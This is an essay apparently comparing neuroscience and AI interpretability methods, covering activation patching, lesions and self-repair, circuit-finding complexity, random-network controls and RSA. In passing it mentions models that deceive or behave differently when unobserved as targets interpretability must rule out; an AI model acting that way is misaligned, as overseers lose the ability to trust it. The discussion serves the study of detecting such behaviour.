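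Researchers can also add activity. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome passed a weak current through small groups of cells in monkeys' visual cortex. The cells in each group responded most strongly to the same direction of motion, and the monkeys then judged more often that a field of moving dots was going in that direction. The AI counterpart is steering, in which researchers push activations along a chosen direction or turn up a feature. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

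These experiments show that activity can cause a behaviour, but not that it normally does. Setting a feature to ten times its maximum puts the model in a state it wouldn't reach by itself. Brain stimulation has the same limitation. According to *Methods matter*, stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes a primate's eyes jump quickly. Either could therefore produce voluntary eye movements, but the stimulation doesn't show how much each contributes.

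### Activation patching

Activation patching partly avoids unnatural values by using activations that the model itself produced on another input. Consider again the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". We can measure the model's preference by subtracting its score for "Sacramento" from its score for "Austin". Suppose the result is 3.0 on this prompt, the clean run. In the corrupted run, the prompt contains "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and the result is −1.0, so the model now prefers "Sacramento". The researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's activation with its value from the clean run. If the result rises to 2.0, the share of the effect that the patch restores is

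(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

It is tempting to conclude that this component does three-quarters of the work, but a second component might also restore 0.75 on its own, and the two can't do 150 percent of the work between them. It therefore helps to patch in the other direction too, by putting corrupted activations into the clean run. Here is what happens if two units carry the relevant information and the researcher patches only one of them:

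| How the units combine | Clean value into corrupted run | Corrupted value into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | Restores the whole effect | Changes nothing |
| Both units are needed | Restores nothing | Removes the whole effect |

A researcher who used only one column could call the same unit all-important or irrelevant.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters too. If the researcher had replaced "Dallas" with "Houston", both runs would have favoured "Austin", leaving no effect to restore. Hu and colleagues note that results can also vary with how researchers measure the output.

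Patching has no exact counterpart in brains. A neuroscientist would have to record every neuron in a population on one trial and impose that exact activity on another trial, and the rest of the brain would have changed in between. The nearest experiments use patterned light to activate chosen neurons. In 2019, two groups activated neurons in the mouse visual cortex that responded to particular striped patterns, and the mice behaved much as if they had seen the stripes. But the groups could control only a small number of neurons and couldn't replay the full activity of the area.

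### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists also use brain damage to test whether two abilities have different mechanisms. If an injury impairs one ability and spares the other, the impaired one may simply be harder. A double dissociation addresses this possibility by adding a case with the opposite pattern. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides, the patient H.M. could repeat a short string of digits but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. Another patient, K.F., could repeat only one or two digits but had fairly normal long-term learning. If long-term learning were just a harder version of repeating digits, K.F. should have had trouble with both.

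Abilities that can be impaired separately do not necessarily depend on separate parts of the brain. In 1995, David Plaut damaged an artificial network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Some damage impaired its pronunciation of concrete words more than abstract ones, and other damage did the reverse, although the network had no separate module for either kind. Lesions of the same size also had quite different effects depending on which connections they removed, so a researcher who reported only the most striking cases could find a dissociation mostly by chance.

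Plaut's work is an early case of neuroscientists learning a useful caution from an artificial network. It also suggests a control for AI researchers, who can damage a model at random thousands of times and check whether their chosen lesion has a more selective effect than the random ones. Neuropsychologists can't run this control on patients because they have to work with whatever injuries their patients have.

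### When the rest of the system reacts

Removing a part also changes the input to every part downstream of it. In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues showed how much this can matter in zebra finches, whose brains have a region called Nif that sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song. When they silenced Nif temporarily, the birds' songs were badly disrupted. When they destroyed it, the songs were disrupted at first but recovered within days.

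Recordings from HVC explained the difference. Losing Nif's input disturbed HVC's activity, and the song recovered as that activity returned towards normal. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* concludes that this indirect effect on HVC could have caused the original deficit. The temporary experiment was more precise in time, but it gave a misleading impression of what Nif does.

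Permanent lesions are not always more reliable. *Methods matter* reports that losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus impairs a primate's eye movements only temporarily, but losing both causes lasting deficits. Each area can evidently make up for the loss of the other, which only the second lesion reveals. After a single lesion, the primate is impaired and then recovers, much as the songbird does, but for a different reason.

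A system can also recover a behaviour without returning to its old state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days before recovering a song very close to the original. Even then, single neurons fired less than usual while the birds weren't singing, and one brain rhythm remained abnormally strong.

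Some compensation is much faster. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait, and then lick left or right. During the wait, the activity of neurons on both sides of an area at the front of the cortex predicts which way the mouse will lick. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the pattern for the correct movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't recover before the wait ended. After they cut the main connection between the hemispheres, each side could still maintain the plan independently. The two sides are therefore partly redundant, and each can correct the other. An experimenter who silenced one side and looked only at the mouse's choices might have concluded that the area had little to do with planning.

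When some cells are silenced, others can take over immediately. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on mice in which researchers tagged 6 percent of the main cells in one part of the hippocampus, choosing those that had been active in a place where the mice received cocaine. When they silenced the tagged cells, a different set of previously quiet cells became active at once. The effect of the silencing therefore included whatever the second set did.

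### Self-repair in language models

Language models show a similar effect, which researchers call self-repair. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Later parts of the models often made up for some of the loss. The size of this correction varied a lot between prompts, and it was sometimes larger than the ablated head's original effect.

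This can happen without any part of the model detecting the damage. One of the two mechanisms identified involves a step near the end of the model that rescales its activations to a standard size. In a simplified example, suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the first number supports the right answer. The length of this list is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so after rescaling, the support is 3/5 = 0.6. If we ablate a head that contributed 1 to each number, the activations become (2, 3), with length about 3.6. The support would have fallen to 2/5 = 0.4 with the old scale, but with the new one it is 2/3.6, or about 0.55. Dividing by a smaller number has offset about three-quarters of the expected loss.

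In the other mechanism, later neurons normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 2 to an answer's score and these neurons subtract half of that, removing the head lowers the score by only 1, because the neurons then stop subtracting 1.

These mechanisms act within one pass through the network and don't change the model's weights, whereas the readjustment in the songbird's HVC took days. A closer counterpart to recovery from a lesion would be to ablate part of a model, train the model further, and see whether the ability comes back.

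AI researchers can also separate a part's direct effect from the reactions to its removal. They can ablate a head while holding all the later parts at their original values, which shows what the head itself contributed, and then release the later parts to see how much they compensate. If Otchy and colleagues could have held HVC's activity at its normal pattern while silencing Nif, they might have had their answer in a single experiment. Neuroscientists don't have the control over brains that this technique requires.

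### Backups and the number of combinations

Redundancy can hide a mechanism even when the rest of the system does not adjust to the damage. If either of two units is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating each one separately has no effect, and a researcher who tests units one at a time will wrongly dismiss both. Ablating units in pairs solves this case but misses sets of three units that can each produce the behaviour alone.

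The number of subsets of neurons to test becomes a problem long before a network has 300 neurons. Ablating 20 units one at a time takes 20 tests, and ablating them in pairs takes 190, but there are 1,048,576 subsets in total. At a thousand tests per second, checking every subset would take about 17 minutes for 20 units and about 35 years for 40.

People would search this way only if they had no good shortcut. Many shortcuts exist, and the formal question is whether any of them can work in every case.

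### What the complexity results prove

Adolfi and colleagues studied this question for multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that make up a transformer's MLP blocks. One task they analyzed is finding a set of units, no larger than a given size, that still produces the network's output on a particular input when all other units are removed. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody has a fast method that works in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding small sets of units to ablate, clamp (fix at a chosen value) or patch in order to change an output is hard in the same sense.

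The problem remains hard for shallower networks, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size under the kinds of approximation studied. It is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit may require going through a vast number of inputs.

Some easier questions do have fast methods. Researchers can find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another by checking each neuron in turn. They can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one unit it needs to do so. A simple method is to remove units one after another until the output changes. The set of units just before the last removal is a quasi-minimal circuit, because it still reproduced the output and needed the unit removed last. With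 20 units, this takes at most 20 tests. But the circuit may contain many other units that do nothing useful.

The result can also depend on the order in which units are tested. Suppose a behaviour needs either unit A alone, or B and C together, and a researcher removes units one at a time, putting back only those whose removal breaks the behaviour. Removing A first leaves B and C, while removing B first leaves A. Both circuits work, but they share no units. Adolfi and colleagues argue that existing automated methods, including Conmy and colleagues' method of removing connections one at a time, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this helps explain why such methods often give interesting results that are also inconsistent, larger than necessary, or unreliable on new inputs.

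Brain researchers who try to explain cognition from its physical implementation also face a computational barrier. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that this barrier would remain even if all the practical obstacles were gone, and that approximation doesn't remove it. Better brain recordings alone therefore wouldn't be enough to explain cognition.

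If the standard conjectures about complexity are right, these worst-case results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to succeed on every network. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to understand. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems because practical instances have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have such structure, though they think the evidence so far is against it. That evidence comes mostly from the mixed performance of current methods, which might also mean that the methods are poor.

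The exact wording of the problems also matters. The main problems require the circuit to give exactly the same output as the network, while practical researchers usually accept a small change. The approximation results are mostly about how large the circuit is or how often a method finds the right answer. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximation of the output for future work, although it is the kind that matters most for everyday interpretability.

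Researchers can also estimate a graph of connections instead of searching for the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for this called CircuitLasso. Its computation grows roughly with the square of the number of units at each location in the model, so doubling the units requires about four times as much computation, whereas it squares the number of subsets. This is consistent with the hardness results because the method doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. It infers the connections from activations instead of testing each one by intervention, so a researcher would still want to intervene on the most important ones.

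### Effects that the intervention creates

An intervention can lead researchers to miss or misjudge a real mechanism. It can also make a part look responsible for a behavior when it isn't. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction in activation space instead of whole units.

Take two units. The first is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, but nothing downstream uses it. The second would affect the output if it were active, but it is zero in both runs. The difference between the two outputs comes from elsewhere in the network. Now suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction, in which both units rise together. The corrupted activations (−1, 0) consist of (−0.5, −0.5) along the diagonal and (−0.5, 0.5) across it. The clean activations have (0.5, 0.5) along the diagonal. Swapping that part in gives

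(0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)

The patch has combined information from an unused unit with a previously inactive pathway. The second unit is now active and changes the output, so the direction wrongly appears to carry the information that the model uses. Patching each unit separately would have exposed the problem here, since neither patch has any effect alone, but in a real model the misleading direction can be spread over thousands of units.

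Finding where a model stores something may also be less useful than it seems. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) studied methods that locate facts in a language model by restoring activations layer by layer. Editing the layers with the largest effects worked no better for changing the facts than editing many other layers. Successfully changing a fact by editing a layer therefore doesn't show that the model stored it there.

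### Whether the limits should worry both fields

The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* argues that neuroscientists are increasingly adopting prediction as a goal while machine-learning researchers are increasingly looking for causal explanations, and that neither group should expect the other's tools to be enough.

The essay argues against relying on prediction with the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms by raising dopamine levels, but it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might therefore predict improvement from headaches, even though curing the headaches with a painkiller wouldn't undo the improvement. A causal explanation has to keep making correct predictions after an intervention like this, and researchers need to measure and manipulate the system's parts to find out which predictions still hold.

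According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several neuroscience teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in large predictive models trained on brain data, but researchers disagree about whether these models will explain how brains work.

But *Trading places* presents intervention as difficult, citing the complexity results, interventions that identify the wrong part as responsible, and simplified descriptions of a network's activity that work on familiar data but fail on new data. It concludes that these failures should give pause to people who hope to use neuroscience's tools on AI and to those who use them on brains. A study of a microprocessor had raised similar doubts about the tools nearly a decade earlier.

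I think the best reply is that good researchers use hypotheses to choose what to test. Li and colleagues suspected that the two hemispheres of the mouse cortex might support each other, and they could test this with a few well-chosen interventions instead of trying every subset of neurons. Nanda and colleagues could likewise test their account of modular addition because the trigonometry predicted which frequencies should matter. A hypothesis can replace millions of possible tests with a handful. The illusions are also much less dangerous when an explanation has to predict several different results.

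This is a good defence of explaining particular behaviours, but weaker for some of the uses AI safety researchers care about. They need a hypothesis and some careful tests to show that a mechanism contributes to deception, but they would have to rule out mechanisms nobody has thought of, on inputs nobody has tried, to show that a model has no other way to deceive anyone. That is much closer to the problems Adolfi and colleagues proved hard. Neuroscientists have little to offer here, because they rarely need to prove that a brain can't do something.

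## Checking the methods on systems already understood

When a lesion study or a sparse autoencoder gives a wrong explanation of a brain or a language model, the mistake can be hard to spot because nobody has the right explanation to compare it with. Researchers can check the method on systems they already understand. It should find a mechanism they know is present, and it should find nothing in a system that can't contain such a mechanism. Both tests are necessary because a method that always reported a mechanism would pass the first.

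### From a radio to a games console

The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik made this point about his own field in *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002). He imagines biologists who get a large supply of identical radios and shoot metal particles at them to see which damaged parts cause which faults. They learn that some parts are essential but not how a radio works, and they could not fix a radio in which every part was intact but one was badly tuned. Engineers can fix radios because they share a precise language for describing circuits, and Lazebnik wanted biologists to develop one for cells.

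A radio is much simpler than a brain, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real version of the test on the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other people had already photographed the chip's circuits, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. A neuroscientist with the same access to a brain would have a perfect map of its connections and a noiseless recording of every cell.

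Jonas and Kording used three games as behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with no player because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, and decodes it into signals that switch on the parts it needs. Small stores called registers hold the numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. They wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead towards this description.

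### Transistors for Donkey Kong

In the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two of them, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Disabling one of the last 186 transistors might stop only Donkey Kong even if that transistor does the same job in every game, so the result doesn't show that the transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong. For example, a transistor in an adder might matter only when a sum carries a 1 into a particular column. If Donkey Kong needs such a sum before its first frame and the other two games don't, disabling the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. It would also stop any other game that needed such a sum that early.

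The label also depends on which games the researchers tried. Each of the 200 transistors whose loss stopped two games would have looked specific to one of them if the researchers had left out the other. A fourth game would probably have removed some of the 186 from the list. Jonas and Kording note that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been doing one kind of arithmetic repeatedly, but neuroscientists find it very hard to identify behaviours that use only one kind of computation.

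### The other analyses

The remaining methods mostly produced results that looked like results from brains.

| Analysis | Result on the chip | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that store information and some that invert signals | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors switched on more often at particular screen brightnesses | None of the five examples shown is directly related to brightness |
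| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between most pairs, but strong across the whole group | Brains show the same pattern, and it reveals little about function |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several real influences, such as from the registers to the accumulator, where results collect | It missed the influence back from the accumulator in one game, and linked two independent parts of the decoder in another |
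| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but don't explain how the chip processes information |

The tuning curves look convincing but can mislead, because the screen's brightness and the processor's work both change as a game moves from one stage to the next. A transistor's activity can therefore follow the brightness of the screen without helping to set it.

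Several of the other results were partly right. The groups of transistors did differ in function, and some of the influences between regions were real. But someone who didn't already understand the chip couldn't have told the real influences from the false ones.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording admit that a chip is very different from a brain. A small team designed the chip in a few years, it behaves the same way every time, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, and they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

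This reply is convincing about noise and size, but less so about software. The games are programs that the chip reads from outside and runs with the same general-purpose parts, so no method could have found a transistor specialised for Donkey Kong. A brain or a trained network stores much of what it has learned in its own connections, so some of its parts may be specialised for a task. The chip is therefore an unusually harsh test for lesion studies, but it is still a useful warning, because researchers could not have told from the lesion counts that the search was hopeless.

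One could also object that good neuroscientists start with a hypothesis, as Li and colleagues did with the mouse cortex. Jonas and Kording say that they tested the naive use of these methods, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. But people argue for recording ever more neurons partly because they expect to get hypotheses from the data, and the chip study is good evidence against relying on that.

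The study has also influenced molecular biology, the field Lazebnik was making fun of. *A dynamical perspective* suggests that single-cell research on gene regulation may have a similar problem, offering a lot of insight into what cells do but often no satisfying account of how they do it.

### Networks with a known answer

Trained artificial networks are more like brains than a processor is, and in 2023 Grace Lindsay and David Bau proposed using them to test neuroscientists' tools. But nobody fully understands most trained networks either, so AI researchers have built networks whose inner workings they chose in advance.

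In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes the fraction of symbols so far that are x. For the sequence x, a, x, x, it should output 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. In the compiled network, an MLP block marks each x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position. Because researchers know that these two parts do the computation, they can check whether a method finds them. Conmy and colleagues tested their method, which removes connections, on two compiled transformers. It recovered the right connections when they set the removed activations to zero.

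Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, though. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the activations, so a method could pass this test and still fail on a network where variables overlap. Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called InterpBench by training small transformers to follow known circuits. These transformers have weights more like those of ordinary models. A good score on such a benchmark is better evidence, but it covers only circuits that people thought of, and a large model may well contain other kinds.

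Sparse autoencoders have passed a simpler test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data from features they had chosen. An autoencoder with enough units recovered those features almost perfectly, but only when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. Researchers studying a real language model can't find that range in the same way, because they don't know the true features.

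### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues' main experiment was the opposite test. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote an explanation of what the feature responded to, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated the feature.

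In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores dropped to nearly chance only in a control that gave a word a new random input vector each time it appeared. This suggests that many of the explanations were about individual words, which still produce different activations in a random network. For example, the activations can contain a feature for the word "river" even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

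The mathematics is simple if we ignore everything except one multiplication by the weights. Suppose an input is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z lists their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths stay the same, so the result is as sparse as before. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random networks with such steps sometimes made the data look even sparser.

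The explanations of the random networks' features may therefore be accurate, but a high average score isn't evidence that training produced those features. Heap and colleagues also found that the range of words a feature responded to did separate the two kinds of network. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models.

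Explanation scores have distinguished trained models from random ones better in other cases. Bricken and colleagues found that the scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and his co-authors found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be a special case, because a rare word already has a specific meaning before the network processes it.

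Several other methods have failed this test. Guided backpropagation, which is meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output, gives similar pictures for trained and random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects more cases, involving methods such as probes, circuit discovery, and causal abstraction, which matches a network's parts to the steps of a simpler program. In one case, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even when the networks were random.

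### How many false discoveries to expect

Testing a method on random networks can show that it produces false discoveries. When researchers test many features at once, they can use statistics to estimate how many false discoveries to expect. Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated the problem of testing many things at once when they scanned a dead salmon with fMRI and found apparent brain activity before correcting for the number of tests.

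Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a connection with deception, and none of them has one. At the 1 percent significance level, about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 features will look significant by chance. If the researcher also tests 50 features that do have a connection and detects them all, the researcher will report about 150 discoveries, of which about two-thirds are false.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, the expected number of false alarms falls from 100 to 0.01. But a real feature with a moderate effect may not meet such a strict threshold. Researchers who can tolerate a few mistakes often instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those they report.

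Neuroscientists found that correcting for multiple tests wasn't enough. In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues showed that widely used ways of analysing fMRI still produced too many false positives. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that research groups got different results when they analysed the same dataset to answer the same question. AI researchers will probably have similar trouble, since they also choose among many ways to run an analysis.

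*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. Suppose a probe is 85 percent accurate on a trained network. The researcher makes B copies with random weights, trains a new probe on each, and counts the copies on which the probe does at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies reaches 85 percent, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies, p could be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01.

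A network with entirely random weights is easy to beat, so the paper suggests other comparisons for other questions, such as randomising just one block of the network or using a copy saved partway through training. None of these comparisons shows which explanation to report when several fit equally well. If two different circuits can each produce a behaviour, both may easily beat every random network. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and looking for an intervention that would tell them apart.

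### Fake copies of features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical method called knockoffs to sparse features. The method adds a fake copy of each feature to the data. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the originals but add no information about what the researcher wants to predict. A real feature should be more useful for that prediction than its copy, while a meaningless one should be less useful than its copy about half the time.

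The test used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the smallest Pythia model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features. A simple classifier used both these features and their fakes to predict whether each sentence was positive or negative. Each feature's score, W, is the size of the classifier's weight on it minus the size of the weight on its fake.

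Meaningless features should have positive and negative scores equally often, so the number of very negative scores is an estimate of how many of the very positive ones are false. To keep the false discovery rate at 10 percent, the method looks for the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This gave a threshold of 0.158, and 129 features passed it. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower, because 12/129 is just under 0.1 and 13/129 is just over. If the method's assumptions hold, we should expect at most about 13 of the 129 to be false.

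Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features tested carry real information about sentiment and that the other three-quarters are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the other three-quarters doesn't follow, because a feature can fail the test if its effect is too weak to detect, and a feature that has nothing to do with film reviews may still represent something else. The 10 percent guarantee also depends on treating the features as following a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for sparse features because they are often exactly zero and never negative.

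A feature counts as "real" here only in the sense that it helps to predict the label, whether or not the model uses it. A feature for the word "awful" in a random network could pass too. Knockoffs limit false positives when researchers test many features at once, but researchers would still need comparisons with random networks to find out what training added, and interventions to find out what the model uses.

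### Simplified models that fail on new data

An explanation can also pass every test on familiar data and then fail on new data. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations, for example by keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most. The simplified versions could match the originals' behavior almost exactly on the training data, but they often matched it less closely on new kinds of examples, such as more deeply nested brackets.

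Suppose, for example, that one direction in a model's activations tracks nesting up to ten levels and another tracks any levels beyond that. If the training data never goes past ten levels, the second direction hardly varies, and removing it does no harm on that data. But the simplified model would then lose count on text with 12 levels, and someone who trusted it would predict a failure that the original model doesn't have. It would be worse for safety if the simplified model left out a part that causes trouble in unusual situations, because someone who trusted it would then miss a real failure.

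A description of a neuron is also a simplified model, and it can fail in the same way. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT. When they used a different dataset, other kinds of sentences activated the neuron most.

It helps here to test the explanation on data that differ from the original data in a planned way, as Friedman and colleagues did. This works best for differences that somebody has thought of. Comparing the trained network with random ones doesn't help, because the explanation may correctly describe the trained network on the original data.

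### What neuroscience's record predicts

Neuroscientists have made slow progress on explaining brains, and some people infer that progress on explaining AI will be slow too. Peter Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) bases its forecast on computational irreducibility, meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what a system will do than to run it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, but there is often no such shortcut for an ecosystem. Park thinks advanced AI systems will be like ecosystems in this respect. He expects that studying their circuits will add little to what testing reveals, and he prefers simple precautions such as limiting what the systems can do.

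Park's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain from the bottom up, which he says failed because of irreducibility. But the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, whom Park quotes, called the attempt "radically premature". That suggests the project failed because people didn't know enough yet, rather than because the brain has no shortcuts.

Park's argument also applies better to some predictions than to others. A commenter on the essay pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Interpretability researchers mostly want the second kind of prediction, such as whether a model will behave differently when it believes that nobody is watching. Park agreed that coarse predictions are more promising but remained somewhat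 pessimistic about them.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is also pessimistic, but relies more on AI researchers' own record. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the field was on track to build something like a highly accurate MRI for AI. Hendrycks replied in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that MRI scans show which brain areas are active in a task but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. He listed methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed, including feature visualization, sparse autoencoders and the BERT neuron's description. He also cited a DeepMind study that took months to analyze a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The parts the study identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

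Hendrycks also argues that nobody can compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong argument against short explanations of a whole model, but a weaker one against explanations of a single behaviour, as the modular-addition network shows. Friedman and colleagues' results do support his worry about unusual cases.

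His alternative is representation engineering, which looks for directions that stand for concepts such as honesty. He argues that meteorologists and psychologists also start with large-scale patterns. But these directions need the same controls as probes, so the failures he lists aren't a good reason to trust the directions more.

Quintin Pope draws the opposite lesson from neuroscience in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021). He imagines researchers studying alien AIs with 1960s technology. They can't pause or copy the AIs, each of which has been trained differently, and they can insert no more than ten electrodes, each much larger than the circuits around it. Under much the same conditions, James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains in 1953 where a small current acted as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963. Most people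 would expect to learn almost nothing with such limited tools. Brains didn't evolve to be easy to interpret, so Pope infers that engineers could build networks that are easier to interpret than brains if they designed them for that purpose.

The example shows less than Pope needs. Olds and Milner learned where to apply a current to change a rat's behaviour, but not how the rat's brain decides what is worth pursuing. Pope counts useful control as a form of interpretability, which makes the record look better than explanations alone would. He also acknowledges that publication bias and overselling probably account for some of the brain results that impressed him.

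Cammarata's retrained version of InceptionV1 better supports Pope's conclusion that engineers can make networks easier to interpret, though people disagree about how Cammarata judges units. If his result holds in language models, neuroscience's record will be a worse guide to AI, because neuroscientists can't redesign the brain to make it easier to study.

These writers also disagree about how much it matters that AI researchers can observe and change everything in a network. Park thinks this will speed up progress only moderately. The microprocessor study supports him, since Jonas and Kording had complete access and still learned little. Pope's example also supports him, because Olds and Milner made an important discovery with very poor access. A rat that keeps returning for more current is much easier to interpret than a processor starting up Donkey Kong, so in both cases, whether the experiment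 could isolate a behaviour seems to have mattered more than access.

Researchers have more access to AI systems than to brains, and this probably helps most with catching mistakes. They can randomise a network's weights a hundred times, build another network with a known circuit, or test an explanation on millions of new inputs, none of which is possible with a person's brain. So neuroscience's record is a reasonable guide to how often a promising method will mislead AI researchers, but they could find the mistakes sooner than neuroscientists did if they ran these controls. In 2025, Heap and colleagues were still recommending that researchers run them routinely.

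## Comparing brains with artificial networks

A trained network can also serve as a model of a brain. Some networks recognise objects or predict the next word about as well as people do, and researchers can control every part of them. If one of these networks worked the way a brain does, neuroscientists could run experiments on it that they could never run on a person. But they would first have to show that it works that way. Good performance isn't enough evidence, just as the answer 408 doesn't show how someone multiplied 17 by 24, so they compare what happens inside the two systems.

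### Comparing patterns of similarity

Researchers usually can't match a network's units to a brain's neurons one by one, because the two systems have different numbers of them and nobody knows which unit corresponds to which neuron. They can instead use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether pairs of stimuli that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other.

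Suppose a researcher shows an animal pictures of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck while recording two neurons. The neurons' firing rates are (4, 0) for the cat, (5, 0) for the dog, (0, 3) for the car and (0, 4) for the truck. The distance between the cat and the dog is 1, and the distance between the cat and the car is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Four pictures make six pairs, so six distances summarize the neurons' responses. The researcher does the same for two artificial networks, each with two units.

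| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cat and truck | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.10 |
| Dog and car | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.10 |
| Dog and truck | 6.40 | 6.40 | 1 |
| Car and truck | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The last step is to correlate the columns. Network A gets a perfect correlation of 1. Network B gets −0.47 because it groups the cat with the car and the dog with the truck, perhaps based on the backgrounds.

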